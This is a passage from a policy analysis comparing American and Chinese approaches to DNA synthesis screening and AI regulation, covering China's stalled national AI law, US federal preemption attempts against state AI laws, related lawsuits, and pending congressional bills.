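Unclear ownership is a better explanation, but only for part of the work, because OSTP was plainly responsible for writing the replacement. OSTP is a small policy office, though, and cannot test software or inspect suppliers. The 2024 framework avoided that problem by letting suppliers vouch for themselves. Once the White House demanded enforcement, some agency had to do the checking. The final policy needed NIST, two departments, the funding agencies and law enforcement to accept a share of it, and such negotiations are slow.

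Staff losses probably slowed the administration's work on DNA screening. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* describes how the administration revived biosecurity work after making deep cuts to the departments responsible. Gerald Parker, who led biosecurity at the White House, left in July 2025, just before the deadline. The May 2025 order had also called for a new policy on high-risk biological research, such as experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. That policy, which Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) covers, came out only in July 2026. Since both documents were late, a staff shortage seems a more likely cause than an objection to DNA screening in particular.

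The effect of low public attention is harder to assess. Newspapers covered grieving parents' lawsuits over companion chatbots, while DNA screening is meant to prevent an attack that has not happened. The White House acted five months after the open letter, but it may have been close to finishing anyway. Attention would have mattered more in Congress, which can take up bills that voters have heard of before a lesser-known bill, even one with few opponents.

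A lack of funding could cause the next delay. NIST's duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy warned that it has to do a great deal in a short time without being sure of the money. If NIST is late in verifying screeners, suppliers will have to wait to use a verified one.

### Chinese rules on DNA suppliers

China does not appear to have any law or rule that specifically requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and sequences. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, comes closest. The law sorts biotechnology research by risk and requires approval or filing for the riskier kinds. Article 39 sets up a control list of important equipment and special biological agents. Organizations that buy listed items must register the purchase and report it to the authorities, and individuals may not buy or own these items.

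Article 39 imposes a legal duty with penalties, and unlike the American policy, it applies regardless of who funds the buyer. But the duty falls on the buyer and covers only listed items. A supplier that receives an order for an unlisted piece of DNA has no duty under the article to ask how the customer plans to use it or to compare the sequence with a database.

Chinese export controls apply to suppliers more directly. A company needs a license to export genetic material associated with the disease-causing properties of listed pathogens, so it has to know what it is shipping. The same order from a customer in China would not require that check. Newer rules have not added one for domestic orders. The State Council's regulation on new biomedical technologies, which took effect in May 2026, covers clinical research on patients.

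In China, the first version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, make and obtain biological weapons, and it advised developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training material. The second version listed the spread of knowledge about such weapons as a separate risk. Both versions address the danger through the model and its data, and neither gives DNA suppliers a role. All three versions of the framework are voluntary, and the chatbot testing standard omits biological weapons, so even the measures for AI developers are at step two.

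American buyers may therefore do more than Chinese law to change Chinese suppliers' practices, at least for now. Hopkins expects access to the US market to spread screening abroad without a treaty, because any company that wants federally funded customers will have to meet the standard. GenScript, which has large operations in Nanjing, already belongs to an international industry group whose members promise to screen orders. But Congress has restricted federal spending on some Chinese biotechnology companies, and a supplier shut out of the American market has no commercial reason to follow American rules. The American policy also would not protect anyone from an order that a Chinese company fills for a customer in China.

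## Attempts at a comprehensive national AI law

US officials can require federally funded laboratories to buy DNA from screened suppliers, but they need an act of Congress to require the same of private buyers. AI regulation has the same problem on a larger scale. In 2024, the European Union adopted a general AI statute that covers many kinds of AI system and penalizes companies that break its rules. Neither China nor the United States has one. China planned an AI law in 2023 but has relied on narrower rules since. Congress has argued as much about overriding state AI laws as about what a federal law should require.

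### China's AI law on and off the agenda

The State Council publishes a legislative work plan each year listing the bills it intends to send to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The 2023 and 2024 plans included a draft AI law. The 2025 plan left it out and included only legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI, a phrase that reappeared in the AI+ Opinions that August. The government never published a draft.

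The State Council gave no reason in the plan. Competition is a plausible one, because DeepSeek's success early in 2025 had raised hopes for Chinese AI just as Washington was loosening its own rules. The government's caution about regulation applied mainly to a national statute. Geopolitechs wrote in September 2025 that the government had become much more cautious about AI regulation in general and that CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding rules, but CAC had issued its labeling measures in March 2025 and would issue its companion chatbot measures a year later.

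Officials began to promise a law again in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would speed up its study of AI legislation that year. On July 31 an NDRC spokesperson went further and promised to speed up the legislative process for an AI law. IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) puts "AI Law" in the marks that Chinese uses for the titles of laws.

The fullest statement came on November 3 from Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's high-technology department. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) quotes Wang as promising to accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation (translated from the Chinese). Wang also promised laws on data, computing power and algorithms, as well as safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Bloomberg covered the announcement as a plan for wide-ranging safety standards. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning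 development to deployment* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's coverage, says the rules would probably apply to DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, but the reports gave no timetable.

"Comprehensive legislation" could mean a single AI law or a group of related ones. The NDRC cannot pass laws, so the commitment is at step one of the scale. A bill can move fairly fast once it reaches the Standing Committee. The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law each passed within about a year of their first reading.

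### The scholars' drafts

Chinese legal scholars have written their own drafts while they wait. None has legal effect, but some of the drafters advise the government.

| Drafting group | First version | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led by Zhou Hui | 2023 | A dedicated AI regulator, and licenses for high-risk activities |
| China University of Political Science and Law and others, led by Zhang Linghan | 2024 | Duties according to risk, and detailed rules on liability |
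| Nanjing University | April 2026 | A short "basic law" of principles, with details in later rules |

Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* compares the first two drafts. The academy's draft would change more, because a new regulator would take over work that CAC, the industry ministry and others now share. It would also turn CAC's filing process into an explicit licensing system. The draft from Zhang Linghan's group, which CSET translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, concentrates on liability and sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse. It also lets developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases, which would help the industry.

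The Nanjing draft would be the easiest for the government to adopt, since ministries would not have to settle their disagreements first. It would also bind companies the least until the ministries settled them. A group at Zhejiang University published a fourth proposal in October 2026.

An updated expert draft in 2025 added protection for whistleblowers, according to AI Safety in China. China's AI rules currently have no equivalent, so a Chinese engineer who reports a dangerous experiment inside a laboratory lacks the AI-specific protection that California gives some employees.

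### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

China's legislature added AI to a national law in October 2025, when it revised the Cybersecurity Law. The first paragraph of the new Article 20, which took effect on January 1, 2026, commits the state to supporting algorithm research and building up training data and computing power. The state also "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision" (translation in Cowhig 2026, *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*).

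All of these tasks belong to the state. The article names no company that must act and sets no penalty for inaction, so it lacks two of the three parts of a binding requirement. AI Safety in China reaches the same conclusion and notes that the article is in a chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity. Although it is law, the article on its own only states a plan.

Zou Xuegeng, a law scholar whose newspaper article Cowhig translated, values the provision more highly. Zou argues that it writes into law the principle that development and security deserve equal weight, which had been scattered across lower-ranking rules. DLA Piper, a law firm, thinks the provision could pave the way for further AI regulation. That is realistic because Chinese ministries need a basis in a law or State Council regulation before they can impose new duties by rule, and CAC can now cite a law that calls for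 monitoring AI risks.

A separate change in the same revision affected companies more directly than the AI article did. It raised the maximum fine for the gravest violations to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. Violations of the 2023 measures on generative AI are punishable under the Cybersecurity Law, so a chatbot provider that fails to stop banned content now faces a larger potential fine.

### The Supreme People's Court opinion

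Chinese courts have also had to decide AI cases without an AI law. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded 250,000 yuan to a voice actor after companies used recordings of her to make an AI voice without her consent. The judges relied on the Civil Code, which protects a person's voice much as it protects a person's image.

On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance for civil disputes involving AI. *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes how the articles apply the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law to deepfakes, voice cloning and false answers from chatbots. For example, someone whose face appears in a fake advertisement can rely on existing rights to their image and reputation.

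The document is an "opinion", a form the court does not use for formal judicial interpretations. Lower courts will follow it, but the duties still come from the laws it explains. It should mainly make rulings more consistent, so that companies in Chengdu and Beijing can predict their liability from the same text.

Civil liability compensates people only after an injury, and the court cannot change that. It therefore does little about a dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone, and nothing requires a developer to test for that danger first.

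### Federal attempts to override state laws

In the United States, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. Congress can preempt state laws explicitly in a statute. A court can also find that Congress did so implicitly, for example because a company cannot obey both laws. The president has no general power to cancel a state law.

Republican leaders first tried to block state AI laws through Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version linked the ban to federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter ban with Senator Ted Cruz, then abandoned the deal and moved to delete the provision. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill and failed.

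| Date | Attempt | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban in the budget bill | The Senate removed it |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | No state law overridden |
| March 2026 | National Policy Framework, sent to Congress | No statute |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | Its sponsors reworked part of it as the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | FTC policy statement on AI accuracy | Still a proposal |
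| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Not passed |

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It required the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to federal broadband program money left over after they had paid for new networks. The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to identify those laws, and Colorado's was the only one the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

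In its July 2025 plan, the White House had only recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. Under the order, a state could lose funds because of its rules. This condition of access applies to state governments instead of companies.

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers EPIC's objections to each federal move since then. Butler is right that the president lacks this power, but the order instead uses lawsuits and lost grants to make state laws more expensive to keep.

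The National Policy Framework of March 20, 2026, asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt some state AI laws, which the order had no power to do. According to the Wilson Center, states would keep their powers over child protection, zoning, and their own purchasing and public services.

The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, and the December order had asked the FTC to explain when that ban overrides a state law that makes developers alter their models' truthful answers. On July 1, 2026, the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement is also weaker than a rule, and a court need not accept an agency's reading of the statute it enforces. *Trump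 administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had already repealed the law that the FTC singled out.

According to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), states were increasingly passing AI laws in June, despite the order issued six months earlier.

### The Justice Department in court

The department has intervened in at least two cases, both filed by Elon Musk's company xAI. On April 24, 2026, the department joined the suit against Colorado's 2024 AI Act, apparently its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

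The Justice Department (2026) based its case on equal protection rather than preemption, alleging that the act violated the Fourteenth Amendment by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between races or sexes while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. No court ruled on this. Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI for the time being (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*), and Governor Polis signed its replacement less than three weeks after the department intervened. The legislature had other reasons to replace the act, including complaints from industry, but the case shows that a lawsuit can help weaken a state law without a judgment.

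Minnesota kept its ban on "nudification" tools after the Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to it in August (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the ban while the case continues. He called it "a direct response to the unique harms stemming from the new technology" (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*), and noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing the images these tools produce. This was an early ruling on one unusually sympathetic law, so it is weak evidence of how a frontier AI law would fare.

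Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has been the subject of these cases. Those laws mostly require companies to disclose and report, so the department's equality argument against Colorado would be hard to use against them. (A separate Justice Department task force, which Dille (2026) describes in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, coordinates enforcement against people and companies that misuse AI.)

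### Bills in Congress

The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. The bill grew out of their Great American AI Act, a June discussion draft that would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating".

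The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the bill. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires audits. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, supports the bill.

As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for businesses that use AI. But California's November recommendations for mandatory independent testing fall within the prohibited areas.

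On November 19 Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. This test is hard to apply when a state law is stricter in one respect and weaker in another. For example, a federal law might give developers 15 days to report an incident but define incidents broadly, while New York kept its 72-hour deadline and narrower definition. Someone would have to decide which law was more protective, and if courts did so case by case, companies could wait years to learn which rules apply.

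Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalize AI systems that people already use. Casar now describes a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

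Neither bill has become law, and all the federal proposals remain at step one. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before early January, when Democrats will control both chambers. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the new Congress to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but think it could produce a federal standard. A Democratic Congress would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to enact a law, so both sides have a reason to bargain over preemption.

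### The case for and against a single law

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want one set of rules for companies that operate nationally. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, contrasted it with "a fifty-state patchwork" in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). State rules for frontier developers are less fragmented than that, because California, New York and Illinois share most of their definitions. The patchwork is a bigger problem for businesses that use AI in hiring or lending, but the bill leaves state rules on those uses unchanged.

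After the June export-control order, Anthropic and Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress gave a stronger reason for a federal statute. Officials have already blocked a model without published criteria or a clear way to appeal. Congress could explicitly give them the power to block models and set limits on it.

Butler and Branch worry that Congress will take power from the states and then do little with it. The record supports them, since the only frontier AI laws in force or awaiting their start date are state laws. But they object to a federal ceiling, which would stop states from going further, and their objection is much weaker against a federal floor, which would let them. A floor, however, gives up the uniformity that makes a federal law attractive to companies. The sponsors will have to decide whose support they need more, the companies' or that of critics like Butler and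 Branch.

In China, the debate over a national AI law is about making the rules coherent. Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who are behind competing drafts of such a law, wrote an article in the journal *Science* with legal experts from industry, including staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek. They argued for simplifying and harmonizing China's AI rules, possibly through one law. Under the current rules, a company with a companion chatbot may have to file its model, register its algorithm, label its output and submit a separate assessment for emotional interaction. The article also supports the existing exemptions for research and open-source models, but urges more caution with the most capable ones. A law based on these proposals would simplify compliance but would not necessarily make the requirements much stricter.

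Others see an advantage in waiting. Ding Xiaodong, a law professor at Renmin University, cites the EU's AI Act as a warning, arguing that AI's risks depend heavily on where people use it, so a single law fits many uses badly. Chinese officials also have reason to wait because CAC can revise a departmental rule much faster than the legislature can amend a law. The companion measures changed substantially in the four months between draft and final text.

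### What narrow rules can and cannot do

Both governments can do a good deal without a general law, but the gaps differ.

| Task | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Review public chatbots before launch | CAC does so under the 2023 measures | No federal agency has a general power to do so |
| Oversee models that a company uses only internally | Outside the 2023 measures | California receives summaries; no current federal duty |
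| Punish a developer heavily | Only by relying on an existing law | Only where a statute sets the penalty |
| Compensate people for deepfakes | Courts use the Civil Code | Depends largely on state law |
| Replace conflicting local rules | National rules already prevail | Needs Congress or a court ruling |

Narrow rules work best when the harm is specific and a regulator already has the tools to address it. They are much less suited to the most capable models, which can be dangerous before anyone offers them to the public. CAC could extend its measures to companies' internal use of models, but it would need the legislature to create penalties large enough to matter to ByteDance or Alibaba. It would also need the cooperation of agencies it does not control, such as the industry ministry. A national law could assign the work to one of those agencies.

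American agencies have less authority to impose binding requirements. The Commerce Department could revive its 2024 reporting requirement under the Defense Production Act, but that would not give it the power to delay a model's release, and the next president could end the requirement as quickly as Trump did.
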